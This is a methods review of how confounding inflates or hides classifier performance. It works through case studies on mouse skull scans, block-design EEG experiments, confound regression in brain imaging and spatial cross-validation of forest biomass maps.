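Without the study names, a biologist could easily take the list of errors as evidence that the network had learned anatomy. Of the 20 errors, six were among the three Sprouty genes, which belong to one family, and another five were among three labels connected with a single regulatory region of the genome. Mutations in related genes can deform the skull in similar ways, so a network that had learned skull shape might well confuse them.

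But researchers tend to study related genes together. The Spry study bred mutations in three Sprouty genes onto the same three strains to compare them. A network that recognised only the study and strain would have to guess among those three genes and would make the same errors. Both explanations predict this pattern, so it does not favour either.

The direction of the errors is no more informative, because 12 of the 16 labels have fewer than ten test mice. On the test set, the network often mistook *Spry4* for the other two Sprouty genes, which might suggest that *Spry4* has the least distinctive effect on the skull. On the validation set, it mistook *Spry2* for the others instead.

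Schuler and Schuler got similar results with a different type of classifier, a standard statistical method trained on the positions of 94 anatomical landmarks, with no image data. Its balanced accuracy in distinguishing controls from mutants was 0.829 on the full test set but near chance on the nine studies that had both classes. The problem therefore comes from how the collection was put together, and changing the model would not remove it.

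### Six checks and what each one permits

Schuler and Schuler turn this analysis into six checks that need only the classifier's predictions and a record of where each sample came from.

| Check | What it permits | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulate labels against groups and other recorded details | Choosing the level (study, strain or finer) at which to test a claim | Whether the model uses the association |
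| Score a group-only baseline | Setting the reference level for the pooled score | How much of the model's score comes from the group |
| Score the model within each group | Estimating the performance that the recorded details don't explain | Whether that remainder reflects the intended trait |
| Measure how often predictions stay within the sample's own group | Finding the errors that cross groups, where the two explanations differ | Whether the model recognises groups, since a perfect classifier would also stay within them |
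| Compare the errors with the labels available in each group | Deciding whether the error pattern counts as extra evidence | Whether errors within a group come from the trait or the group |
| Compare error asymmetries between test and validation sets | Discarding asymmetries that don't recur | Whether the rest would recur in independent data |

The first three checks also work for predicting a continuous value. Schuler and Schuler say that none of the checks is new on its own. They put the tabulation first because the usual tests for confounding shuffle the labels within a group or resample the groups for a given label, and neither is possible when a group has only one label or a label occurs in only one group.

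The checks have no threshold for how much confounding is too much. Schuler and Schuler demonstrated them on one extremely confounded collection, so it is unclear how well the checks would detect weaker confounding. They also miss any group that nobody recorded.

### Testing within a group and its price

Within one study, the study's identity can't help the classifier, so labels that share a study, such as the three Sprouty genes, can be tested against each other even though no other study has them. Within the multi-label studies and strains, the gene network's accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, against 0.48 to 0.54 for always guessing the most common label. It could not tell *Isl1* from *Msx1* at all. Only three studies had more than five test controls, and their AUCs for separating controls from mutants were 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59.

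The other six studies had at most five test controls each. If the network recognises three of five controls, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would recognise is 0.15 to 0.95. Mice with different labels may also differ in other ways within a group. In one strain of the Enhancer study, zygosity separates the labels almost completely, so a classifier that detected zygosity would appear to recognise the gene.

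To get more precise estimates, Schuler and Schuler built a matched cohort of 924 skulls from seven studies, in which every combination of study, strain, life phase and sex had as many controls as mutants. A classifier given only those four details now scored at chance. They retrained the network three times from different random starting points, and its average AUC over the combinations was 0.77 to 0.79 across the runs. The best landmark classifier reached 0.72, but the interval for the difference between it and the network included zero in two of the three runs. Some of the signal is skull size, because the mutants in several studies have clearly larger or smaller skulls than their controls.

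All seven studies in the matched cohort have both classes, so it allows group-held-out evaluation, which is impossible for the gene labels. The network's AUC on a held-out study averaged 0.63 to 0.65, no better than the best of the simpler classifiers. In a study of the *Shh* gene, mutants had larger skulls than controls, while in the other studies their skulls were smaller or similar in size. The network separated the two classes when this study was in the training data but performed at chance or below when it was held out.

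This failure is hard to interpret. Mutations in different genes can change the skull differently, so a network that had learned real anatomy from six studies might still fail on the seventh. The network may also have used differences between scanning sessions within a study. The laboratory used three scanners, and MusMorph doesn't record which one scanned each mouse.

Schuler and Schuler accept a random split for claims about new mice from the same studies. For claims about the effect of a mutation, they would compare mice within a study. They also recommend that every contributing laboratory deposit about as many controls as mutants and record their litter and scanning batch. This would make the within-study comparison precise enough to be useful, but only for future data.

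### One block of images per class

A group in the skull collection is a study, but in a brain recording it can be a stretch of 25 seconds. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues showed people photographs of 40 kinds of object, such as dogs, pianos and pizzas, while recording their EEG with 128 electrodes. A neural network identified the kind of object from the recording with about 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance.

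In an earlier version of the paper, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2016) report that each person saw all 50 images of one class in a row, for half a second each, then a black screen for 10 seconds before the next class. Each class therefore had exactly one block per person. The team used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept everyone's recordings for a given image in the same split.

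This is group-held-out evaluation, with the image as the group. It prevents the network from recognising an image it has already seen, but the test images still come from the same blocks as the training images. If the team picked the test images at random and kept 80% of the images for training, roughly 96% of the test images would come directly before or after a training image of the same class. EEG signals drift slowly with sweat, fatigue and the contact between electrode and skin, so recordings made a second apart resemble each other whatever the person is looking at.

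### Testing the block explanation

Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, tested whether the network had learned the block instead of the object. They first reanalysed the published recordings and found that a classifier given a single millisecond of signal, taken at a random moment while the image was on the screen, was still right more than 90% of the time. The brain's response to an image unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so the classifier can't have needed that response to choose the right label.

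They then repeated the experiment with the same images, both in blocks by class and with all classes in random order. In a third analysis they kept the recordings made in random order but replaced the true classes with an arbitrary label for each 50-image stretch of the session, unrelated to what the person saw. *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper, gives the results for one person. The table shows the best accuracy among five classifiers, with and without a filter that removes slow drift.

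| Order of images | Labels | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In blocks by class | True class | 60.5% | 100% |
| Random | True class | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Random | Arbitrary, one per stretch | 47.7% | 100% |

When the order was random, the classifiers performed at chance on the true classes, but they predicted the meaningless labels almost as well as they had predicted the true classes in the block design. The final version of the paper covers six people and reports the same broad pattern.

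The 2017 team wrote that they had filtered their data, but told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint. When Li and colleagues added a filter to the original code and data, accuracy fell from about 93% to about 30%. Filtering removes only part of the problem, as the 47.7% shows.

When whole people were held out, so that no test block appeared in training, accuracy on the published recordings was about 3%. But EEG differs a lot between people, so a classifier might fail on a new person even if it had learned a real response. Li and colleagues therefore also recorded one person, wearing the same cap, in three separate block-design runs, then trained on one run and tested on another. When both runs showed the classes in the same order, accuracy stayed above chance without the filter and fell to chance with it. When the order differed, accuracy was at chance even without the filter.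 Testing on a second recording therefore doesn't remove the confound if it repeats the order of the first, because the time since the start still predicts the class.

Li and colleagues concluded that no way of splitting the published data could fix the confound. They also examined 122 recent EEG classification papers and found similar problems in a significant fraction of them.

### The original authors' reply

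In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accepted that slow drift in unfiltered data had inflated the 83%, but argued that a real signal remained. Their newer network reached 48.8% on the same recordings using only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, which are far too high to carry slow drift directly.

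They ran their own test for drift using the 10 seconds of black screen between blocks. If the classifier relied on drift, it should assign these seconds to the class shown just before or just after. It did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, depending on the network and frequencies, compared with 5% by chance. They also recorded six people viewing images in random order. With an arbitrary label for each stretch of the recording, accuracy was at most 11.4%, far below what Li and colleagues had found. With the true classes, it was at chance.

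Palazzo and colleagues blamed the difference on how Li and colleagues had run their sessions. Each recording lasted over 23 minutes with no reported break, whereas the original experiment had four sessions, each with about four minutes of images. Palazzo and colleagues argued that tired people stop attending to the images, which leaves mostly drift to classify. They also argued that a random order suppresses the signal the experiment is meant to detect, because images in rapid random order produce overlapping brain responses and people respond more consistently when they see one class at a time.

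The objection about long sessions is plausible, so the 100% in the table probably overstates how much drift the 2017 recordings contain. The black-screen test is less convincing, because a person's state may differ between looking at pictures and looking at a black screen. A classifier could therefore use a feature of the block that disappears when the images do. Fast frequencies don't rule out a block effect either, since scalp electrodes also pick up muscle activity, and muscle tension can last for a whole block.

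No further analysis of those recordings could separate these possibilities. Each person has 50 recordings per class, but all 50 come from one block, so comparing dogs with pianos means comparing one block with another. A split within blocks leaves the block effect in both training and test data, a split by block removes the class from training, and a split by person requires the classifier to work despite differences between people. The two sides could also disagree about why accuracy was at chance in random order, with one concluding that there was little to decode and the other blaming the rapid presentation.

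### Recording again in random order

*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2021) reports data that address several of these objections. One man viewed 40,000 images, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, in random order. Each image stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a blank second, which reduced the overlap between responses. The average signal in every one of the 100 runs showed a clear response when an image appeared, so he was looking at the screen.

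Random five-fold cross-validation is a sound test of these data for this person, because time no longer predicts the class. The best of eight classifiers had an accuracy of 7.0%, clearly above the 2.5% expected by chance but far below the earlier 83% and 48.8%. The network that had reached 48.8% in the reply scored 2.5%. Ahmed and colleagues explain the earlier results by saying that "the EEG signal encodes a clock", which a classifier can use whenever the class depends on the time.

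Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, reanalysed the same recordings after averaging several responses to the same class to reduce noise. They averaged training and test recordings separately, so no recording contributed to both. With averages of 20, the best classifier reached 17.5%. Classifying averages is a different task from classifying single responses, so this result doesn't make the 7.0% an underestimate. Some classifiers also performed above chance on the earlier random-order recordings by Li and colleagues. Those recordings therefore contain some information about the images, and the participants can't have been as inattentive as the reply suggested. The network from the reply remained at chance on both data sets.

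The new recordings used different people and equipment, so they can't show exactly what the 2017 network learned. But a network that scored nearly 50% on the old data learned nothing detectable from 20 times as many images per class shown in random order. The block design is therefore the most likely source of most of that 50%. Recording the new data took ten sessions of about six hours each over half a year.

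Some later projects use simpler precautions. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) trains on the first 30 images of each class and tests on the last 20, to reduce the effect of time. If each class's images appear in one continuous block, though, the training and test images still share that block, and the last training image comes right before the first test image.

A classifier's errors can show that it has learned when the data were recorded, if they follow the order of recording and have no other plausible explanation. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a data set in which people wrote one letter repeatedly before moving on to the next. The classifier's errors were concentrated between neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than only between letters written with similar movements. If the letters were recorded in alphabetical order,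 those neighbours were recorded one after the other. Unlike the Sprouty errors, these have no tempting biological explanation.

Experimenters can keep the stronger responses of a block design by spreading each condition over several blocks, which Li and colleagues note is the usual practice in neuroscience. If each class has five short blocks, for example, and the order of the classes changes each round, the analyst can train on four blocks per class and test on the fifth. The classifier then can't infer the class from the block or the time since the start of the session.

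## Brain scans: balancing a confounder or regressing it out

Ahmed and colleagues could remove the confounding from the EEG experiment by showing the images again in random order. Researchers can't randomize a confounder that is a trait of the person, so in brain-scan studies they often correct for it after collecting the data. A common test case is predicting a person's sex from brain structure. Men have on average about 15% more space inside the skull than women, so a classifier can do well just by estimating size, but researchers usually want to know whether particular regions differ.

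Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, compared several corrections on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. They used maps of grey-matter volume at 412,473 points and of white-matter structure at 128,340 points. A linear support vector machine predicted sex in ten-fold cross-validation. Brain size correlated with sex at 0.59 when measured from grey matter and at 0.65 when measured from white matter. A classifier given only brain size reached F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.78, where they take 0.5 as chance.

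Unlike the hospital in the pneumonia example, brain size is correlated with sex in the whole population, not just in the sample. A score that isn't corrected for brain size is therefore a fair estimate of how well the classifier will do on the next people scanned, but it overstates the evidence that men's and women's brains differ in anything besides size. Adding brain size to the classifier's inputs does not fix this, because the score then measures how well all the inputs together predict sex.

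| Correction | People used | F1 score on the real scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | Significantly above chance |
| Subsampling | 117 (grey matter), 131 (white matter) | Often as high as with no correction, or higher |
| Regression on the whole dataset | 217 | Below chance in all white-matter analyses and some grey-matter ones |
| Regression inside each training fold | 217 | Lower than with no correction, always above chance |

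### Why the score rose after subsampling

To balance the sample, Snoek and colleagues dropped people until the correlation between brain size and sex was no longer significant at the 0.1 level. They then searched for a set of ten folds that met the same condition in every split. Balancing removed 46% of the people from the grey-matter analysis and 40% from the white-matter one. Scores often rose, even though losing that much data and the information from brain size should have lowered them.

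They looked for the cause by simulating 1,000 datasets with a single feature and examining the one in which subsampling raised accuracy most, from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong, compared with 20% of the retained ones. The most extreme of 1,000 datasets is weak evidence of the usual size of the effect, but in the real scans, too, the classifier did significantly better on the people they had kept than on those they had discarded.

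A small example reproduces the effect. Suppose a certain region takes up an unusually large share of the brain in some people, and this trait is more common in men and also more common in small brains. The classifier labels everyone with the trait a man.

| Sex and brain size | People | With enlarged region | Kept | Kept, with enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, large | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
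| Men, small | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Women, large | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Women, small | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

In the full sample, the classifier correctly classifies 58 men and 58 women, an accuracy of 0.58. Its accuracy is 0.70 in the balanced subsample (56 of 80 people) and 0.50 among the 120 discarded people. The discarded people are large-brained men and small-brained women, who are hard to classify because sex and brain size shift the feature in opposite directions.

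Snoek and colleagues call the higher score a positive bias and compare subsampling to circular analysis, in which the data influence the choice of what to analyse. The comparison seems too strong, because their procedure selects people by sex and brain size without using the rest of the scan. Subsampling leaves the error rate for each combination of sex and size unchanged, so 70% is the correct accuracy for a population in which sex and brain size are unrelated. It overstates accuracy for people like those in the study, whom the classifier labels correctly 58% of the time.

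### Regression on the whole dataset and inside the folds

The other correction keeps everyone and changes the features. For each point j in the scan, the analyst fits a straight line that predicts the feature from brain size, and keeps only the distance from that line:

X_j = Cβ_j + ε

β̂_j = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX_j

X_j,corrected = X_j − Cβ̂_j

X_j holds the values of the feature for all N people. C has N rows and two columns, one of ones and one of brain sizes. In whole-dataset regression the analyst does this once, before splitting the data. In fold-wise regression the analyst estimates the line from the training people only and applies it to both parts:

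β̂_j,train = (C_trainᵀC_train)⁻¹C_trainᵀX_j,train

X_j,test,corrected = X_j,test − C_testβ̂_j,train

Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset can push the score below chance. In a sample of 217 people, even a feature unrelated to sex will typically correlate with it by about 0.068 in either direction. If brain size and sex correlate at r, the regression multiplies this spread by about √(1 − r²). With r at 0.645, the spread shrinks to about 0.052. The features are then less correlated with sex than chance would leave them, so a difference between men and women in the training folds tends to reverse in the test fold, as it did after ComBat on fully confounded batches.

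Snoek and colleagues confirmed this on random data. Accuracy fell as they added features and as the confounder became more strongly correlated with the label, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. With fold-wise regression, accuracy stayed at 50% throughout because the line was fitted without the test people.

A bias in this direction can hide a real effect. In 2013 Todd and colleagues regressed reaction times out of a whole dataset and could no longer decode which of two rules a person was following in many brain regions where they had decoded it before. Another team accounted for reaction times earlier, while estimating the patterns of brain activity, and could still decode the rules in many regions. Snoek and colleagues suspect that the whole-dataset regression caused Todd and colleagues' null result.

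In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) compared whole-dataset and fold-wise regression. They predicted sex from resting brain activity in 377 young adults and tested the models on 54 others from the same project. Without correction, the cross-validated AUC was 0.838 for a measure of local synchrony and 0.874 for correlations between regions. Whole-dataset regression lowered balanced accuracy almost to chance, while the fold-wise estimates were closer to the models' performance on the 54 new people. On a third sample, from a different scanner and with people aged 6 to 85, none of the four ways they tried of applying the correction was consistently best.

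### A balanced experiment with 0% accuracy

When the experimenter controls the order of events, balancing it in advance avoids discarding anyone, but this can still fail if the folds undo the balance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two conditions, A and B, and four scanning runs. Each run contains one trial of each condition. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, which psychologists call *counterbalancing*. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the signal is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second one.

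| Run | Signal for A | Signal for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. If we leave out run 1 and train on runs 2 to 4, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the training data, so the classifier learns that high signals mean A. In run 1 the signal is 10 for A and 20 for B, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens in every fold, because removing a run always leaves the opposite order in the majority, so accuracy is 0%.

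Larger experiments give less extreme results, but Görgen and colleagues warn that the bias can still suppress a real effect. Adding runs per person does not remove it. The same problem can arise whenever an experimenter crosses two factors, including in sets of prompts for testing language models.

Choosing the order at random for each run gives 50% accuracy on average, but never in a single experiment of this size. Three eighths of the possible sequences give 0%, half give 75% and one eighth give 100%. Holding out two runs at a time, one of each order, gives 50% every time because the order is balanced in both training and test data.

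The usual control analysis would miss the fault. Even if people react more slowly in second trials, a t-test on reaction times finds no difference between the conditions. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the main analysis, with the same folds and classifier, on the design itself, which here means replacing the brain signal with the trial number. This gives 0% accuracy, and the researcher can run it before scanning anyone.

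They also show that an analysis can overstate performance even when its classes look balanced. Seventeen people pressed a button twelve times per run with the left hand and three times with the right. The analysis used one averaged brain pattern per hand per run, so the classes were equal in number. A linear classifier could tell the hands apart across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, although the blood-flow signal that the scanner measures takes about four seconds to respond. The averages of three presses were noisier than the averages of twelve, so a boundary right beside the tightly grouped twelve-press averages classifies nearly all of them correctly, along with about half of the scattered three-press averages, for an accuracy of about 75%. When the researchers used twelve presses for each hand, no early cluster in the brain survived the correction for multiple tests.

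### Regression can put the confounder back

Fold-wise regression removes the linear relation between each feature and the confounder, and a linear classifier can use nothing else. Other classifiers can. In the two-laboratory example, 66% of the samples from A and 34% of those from B have a "yes" on the real feature. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and regress out the laboratory, which amounts to subtracting each laboratory's average:

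| Laboratory | Feature | Corrected value | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | −0.66 | 135 | 35 |
| B | no | −0.34 | 15 | 315 |
| A | yes | 0.34 | 315 | 15 |
| B | yes | 0.66 | 35 | 135 |

A single threshold at 0 gives an accuracy of 0.70, as it should. But the correction turned the feature's two values into four, each belonging to one laboratory. A decision tree with three thresholds can therefore recover the laboratory from the corrected feature and score 0.90, even if the laboratories differed only in their averages in the raw data. Estimating the averages inside the training folds doesn't prevent this, because test samples from A receive the same two values as training samples from A.

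Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023, first released in 2022) found in *Confound-leakage* that regressing out a confounder can raise prediction scores on real data. They used ten public datasets, five for classification and five for predicting a number, and regressed out the strongest possible confounder, the label itself. Although this should make prediction harder, the score rose on seven datasets with a random forest, eight with a single decision tree, seven with a small neural network and five with a nonlinear support vector machine. It fell with linear models. Regressing out weaker, simulated confounders, whose correlation with the label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, raised the random forest's score on five of the ten datasets.

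A higher score could also mean that the correction had removed noise and uncovered a real signal. To test this, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the cases before the regression, which destroys any information about the label. On data about bank customers, a decision tree had an AUC of 0.75 with the raw features and 0.98 after the regression. With shuffled features, its AUC was 0.48 before the regression and 0.99 after. The correction must have added information about the label, although the corrected features were almost identical to the originals (median correlation 0.99).

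Skewed features can leak information, as can features with few distinct values. Subtracting an average shifts skewed distributions by different amounts relative to their peaks. After researchers regressed an unrelated label out of 100 random skewed features, a random forest given those features explained 23% of the label's variance. It explained none when the features were normally distributed.

In a clinical example, a random forest used 6,016 features from speech recordings to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 126 people, with an AUC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score inside the folds raised the AUC to 0.86, and regressing out the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. Shuffled features still gave 0.84 after that regression. Depression correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, so the classifier was probably recognising depressed people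 from features that were supposed to contain no information about depression.

The shuffling test can miss leakage that depends on how a feature and the confounder vary together, and Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that rules it out. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, a later study, reports slightly higher scores with confound removal than without it, and attributes the gap to leakage from sex, age and education. Without a shuffled comparison, the gap could also come from the removal of noise.

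### Recent evidence on which correction to use

For a linear classifier and a confounder with a linear effect, fold-wise regression still has the best support. Neural networks need something else, because they build their own features from the image. A common approach is to train the network and regress the confounder out of what it has learned afterwards. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, show why this usually leaves a bias. They assume that the outcome Y depends on the image X and the confounder Z through separate terms:

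E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z).

A network that sees only the image learns f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X], where the second term is its guess at the confounder's effect. Regressing Z out afterwards leaves

E[f_Z(Z) | X] − E[ E[f_Z(Z) | X] | Z ].

Their example is alcohol misuse, which is related to sex for social reasons. A network that can partly infer sex from a scan predicts more misuse for male-looking brains. Subtracting each sex's average prediction removes the average difference between men and women, but within each sex, people with more male-looking brains still get higher predictions.

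Pfeuffer and colleagues instead refit the network's last layer with the confounder as an additional input, which lets them estimate the image's effect separately from the confounder's. They fit this layer on different data from the rest of the network. In simulations, the estimate of the image's effect approached the true value as the sample grew. On real brain scans with confounding they had induced, the method brought performance close to that of a network trained on unconfounded data.

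The bound on the method's error grows with 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ measures how well the image and the confounder can predict each other. If the confounder can be computed exactly from the image, ρ is 1, and no amount of data can separate the two effects. Snoek and colleagues computed brain size from the scans themselves, so brain size comes close to this case. For a confounder that can be computed exactly, the leftover term above is zero, and regressing it out after training is enough. The new method should help most with age and sex, which can be only partly predicted from a scan.

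Regressing out a confounder with one linear model for all scanning sites can also distort the difference between patients and healthy people. *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026) proves that this happens if the effect of, say, age varies between sites and the two groups differ in age within a site. Fitting the correction separately at each site removes this distortion, provided each site has enough people.

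Researchers also have to choose which variables to regress out. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, object to removing every recorded variable to be safe, and propose first using permutation tests to measure the bias from a set of variables. A 2022 study of teenagers, *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, checked each correction more directly by testing whether the scans could still predict sex and recruitment site, and whether sex and site could still predict drinking.

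### What balancing costs

Subsampling mainly removes the cases furthest from the overlap. *Confounds in neuroimaging*, on predicting muscle strength from brain scans, notes that matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data from the strongest and weakest people, so the classifier would never train on them. Each additional confounder leaves fewer matches, and a continuous one such as age has to be divided into bands first.

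Oversampling keeps everyone and repeats people from the rare combinations. If the analyst does this before splitting the data, copies of one person can end up in both the training and test sets. *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* avoided this by repeating male patients only within the training folds, until the sex ratio was similar among patients who recovered and those who did not. This makes the classifier less likely to use sex, but the test folds kept their original mix, so using sex would still raise the score and the evaluation is not balanced.

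Neither kind of resampling corrects for an unmeasured confounder. Snoek and colleagues give the example of schizophrenia, which is more common in men and often occurs together with substance abuse. Sex and substance abuse both affect grey matter. Patients and healthy people in a sample can include the same proportion of men but still differ in drug use, and a classifier that detects drug use will still score well on the balanced data. Regression has the same limitation because it removes only the variables in C.

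Balancing also changes which population the score applies to. As More and colleagues point out, matching men and women on brain size leaves a sample from the extremes of the population, mostly men with small brains and women with large ones. The 0.70 in the example with the enlarged region applies to a nonexistent population in which as many women as men have large brains.

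## Forest maps: holding out whole regions

The groups in the earlier cases had clear edges: each radiograph came from one hospital and each skull from one study. Places on a map have no such edges. Two forest plots a kilometre apart usually share their soil, rainfall and logging history, two plots 50 km apart share less, and the resemblance fades gradually. Ecologists call this *spatial autocorrelation* and measure it with a variogram, a curve of

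γ(h) = ½ · average of [z(s) − z(s′)]²

over all pairs of places s and s′ that lie a distance h apart, where z is the quantity on the map. The curve rises with distance and usually levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond it, two places are no more alike than any two picked at random.

When an analyst assigns plots to folds at random, most held-out plots have close neighbours in the training data. A model can then predict a plot well by identifying roughly where it is, much as the record-wise classifiers identified patients.

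### Biomass in central Africa

Forest biomass, the mass of the living trees, determines how much carbon a forest stores. Two reference maps of tropical biomass had good validation scores, yet they show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the validation method was at fault and tested it on a model built in the same way as the maps. Their data came from inventories of 113 logging concessions in five countries, with 191,563 plots and 11.8 million trees. They averaged the plots into pixels 1 km wide and dropped pixels with too few plots or with thin or disturbed forest, leaving 28,225. A random forest predicted each pixel's biomass from nine satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

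| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 regions, each held out in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

Here, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass. Ploton and colleagues chose the size of the regions using the variogram, which showed that biomass was correlated between locations up to about 120 km apart. They therefore let each region span at most 150 km.

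Test pixels at the edge of a held-out region still have training pixels just across the border, so the researchers also ran a test that controls the distance between the two. For each of 1,000 test pixels, they removed all training pixels within a given radius, which they increased from 0 to 150 km. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km.

A random forest that received only latitude and longitude, the equivalent of a group-only baseline, did about as well at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables could locate a pixel with a typical error of about 25 km, so the model had probably used them mainly to identify location. A common diagnostic that checks a model's errors for spatial patterns found no problem after random cross-validation because the model had already fitted the pattern. Ploton and colleagues found a similar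 problem in a published global map of soil nematodes, which are microscopic worms. The map's model had an R² of 0.86 in random cross-validation, and coordinates alone gave 0.80.

### The case for sampling the map at random

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, rejected the remedy. They define the accuracy of a map as a property of the finished map, for example its root mean squared error over all N cells:

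RMSE = √[(1/N) · Σᵢ (ẑ(sᵢ) − z(sᵢ))²]

where ẑ(sᵢ) is the predicted value in cell i and z(sᵢ) the true one. Nothing in this definition requires a cell to be far from the training plots. An analyst can estimate the RMSE from a *probability sample*, in which every cell has a known, nonzero chance of selection. With the simplest design, the analyst picks cells at random, measures them and computes the same formula on them. Some will lie next to a training plot, but in the same proportion as in the map. The estimate is unbiased however strong the autocorrelation, because the randomness comes from the selection of cells and not from a model of the forest.

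Holding out whole regions takes the easiest cells to predict out of the test. It can also remove entire environments from the training data, so the model has to extrapolate to conditions that training on all the plots would have covered. Wadoux and colleagues see a dilemma here, because the analyst wants test plots that are far from the training plots but not in unfamiliar environments, and distant plots are usually in unfamiliar environments.

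They tested the argument on a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin, where they treated an existing biomass map as the truth. They trained a random forest on 500 cells, using 28 environmental variables, and compared four estimates of the predicted map's error with its actual error over the whole rectangle. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training cells.

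| Estimate of the error | Training cells on a regular grid | Training cells at random | Training cells in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 cells | unbiased | unbiased | unbiased |
| Random k-fold cross-validation | nearly unbiased | nearly unbiased | too low |
| Whole regions held out | too high | too high | too high |
| One cell held out, with a buffer | far too high | far too high | far too high |

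The geometry explains the last row. With 500 training cells placed at random in this rectangle, a typical place on the map is about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffer, however, excluded training cells within 350 km of each test cell, slightly more than the range of the variogram. For a test cell in the middle of the rectangle, that removes a quarter of the area from training. Little raised the concern that subject-wise splits could overestimate the error in this way, and comparison with the true error here confirms that holding out groups can do so.

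The simulation does not justify the R² of 0.53 from central Africa. Those plots lie in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, which resembles the design in which random cross-validation was also too optimistic. The right figure depends on how far the map's pixels lie from the plots. Half of them might be as close to a plot as the held-out pixels are under random splitting, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes. The other half might be more than 100 km away, where the model does no better than predicting the average and the error is 82 tonnes. The error over the map would then be √[(56.5² + 82²)/2], or about 70 tonnes. Random cross-validation would understate the error for such a map, and holding out regions, which gives 77.5 tonnes, would overstate it. Ploton and colleagues came close to this calculation when they converted each pixel's distance from the nearest plot into an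 expected R² and mapped the result.

### Two simulations, two targets

In an earlier simulation, described in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) generated 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended on four spatially autocorrelated variables. Random cross-validation underestimated the error of a random forest. Holding out blocks gave estimates much closer to the true error, provided the blocks were substantially wider than the range of the autocorrelation in the model's errors, which was about 10 cells.

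Roberts and colleagues measured each model's true error on the 99 other landscapes, whereas Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the rest of the landscape that supplied the training cells, so both results can be right. A model that will map a new region needs a test on distant places, but one that will fill gaps in a well-sampled region does not.

### Matching the distances

Most maps fall between these two cases. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, proposed folds that imitate the distances the model will face when it fills in the map. The method is called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching, and it works as follows:

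1. For every place on the map, find the distance to the nearest training plot. For every training plot, find the distance to the nearest other plot.
2. Test statistically whether the plots lie closer to each other than the map's places lie to the plots. If they do not, use random folds.
3. If they do, group the plots into clusters by their coordinates, trying up to 100 different numbers of clusters, and merge the clusters into k folds each time.
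4. Keep the folds for which the distances from test plots to training plots best match those from the map's places to the plots.

The measure of the match is

W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr,

where G_map(r) is the share of the map's places that have a training plot within distance r, and G_test(r) is the share of held-out plots that do. If every held-out plot were 5 km from its nearest training plot and every place on the map 30 km from one, W would be 25 km.

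Linnenbrink and colleagues simulated a variable across the Iberian Peninsula and sampled 100 plots in five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered. The matched folds gave reasonably reliable estimates for all the patterns, although the estimates varied more when the plots were strongly clustered. Random folds gave unreliable estimates for clustered plots, and folds made from ten compact regions overestimated the error in nearly every case. Across all the candidate folds, including poor matches, the estimated accuracy tended to be further off when W was larger, and W accounted for 60% to 73% of the variation in how far off it was, depending on the measure. With 4,000 strongly clustered plots, assigning the matched folds and training took 1.2 minutes, compared with 4.8 days for an earlier version that held out one plot at a time.

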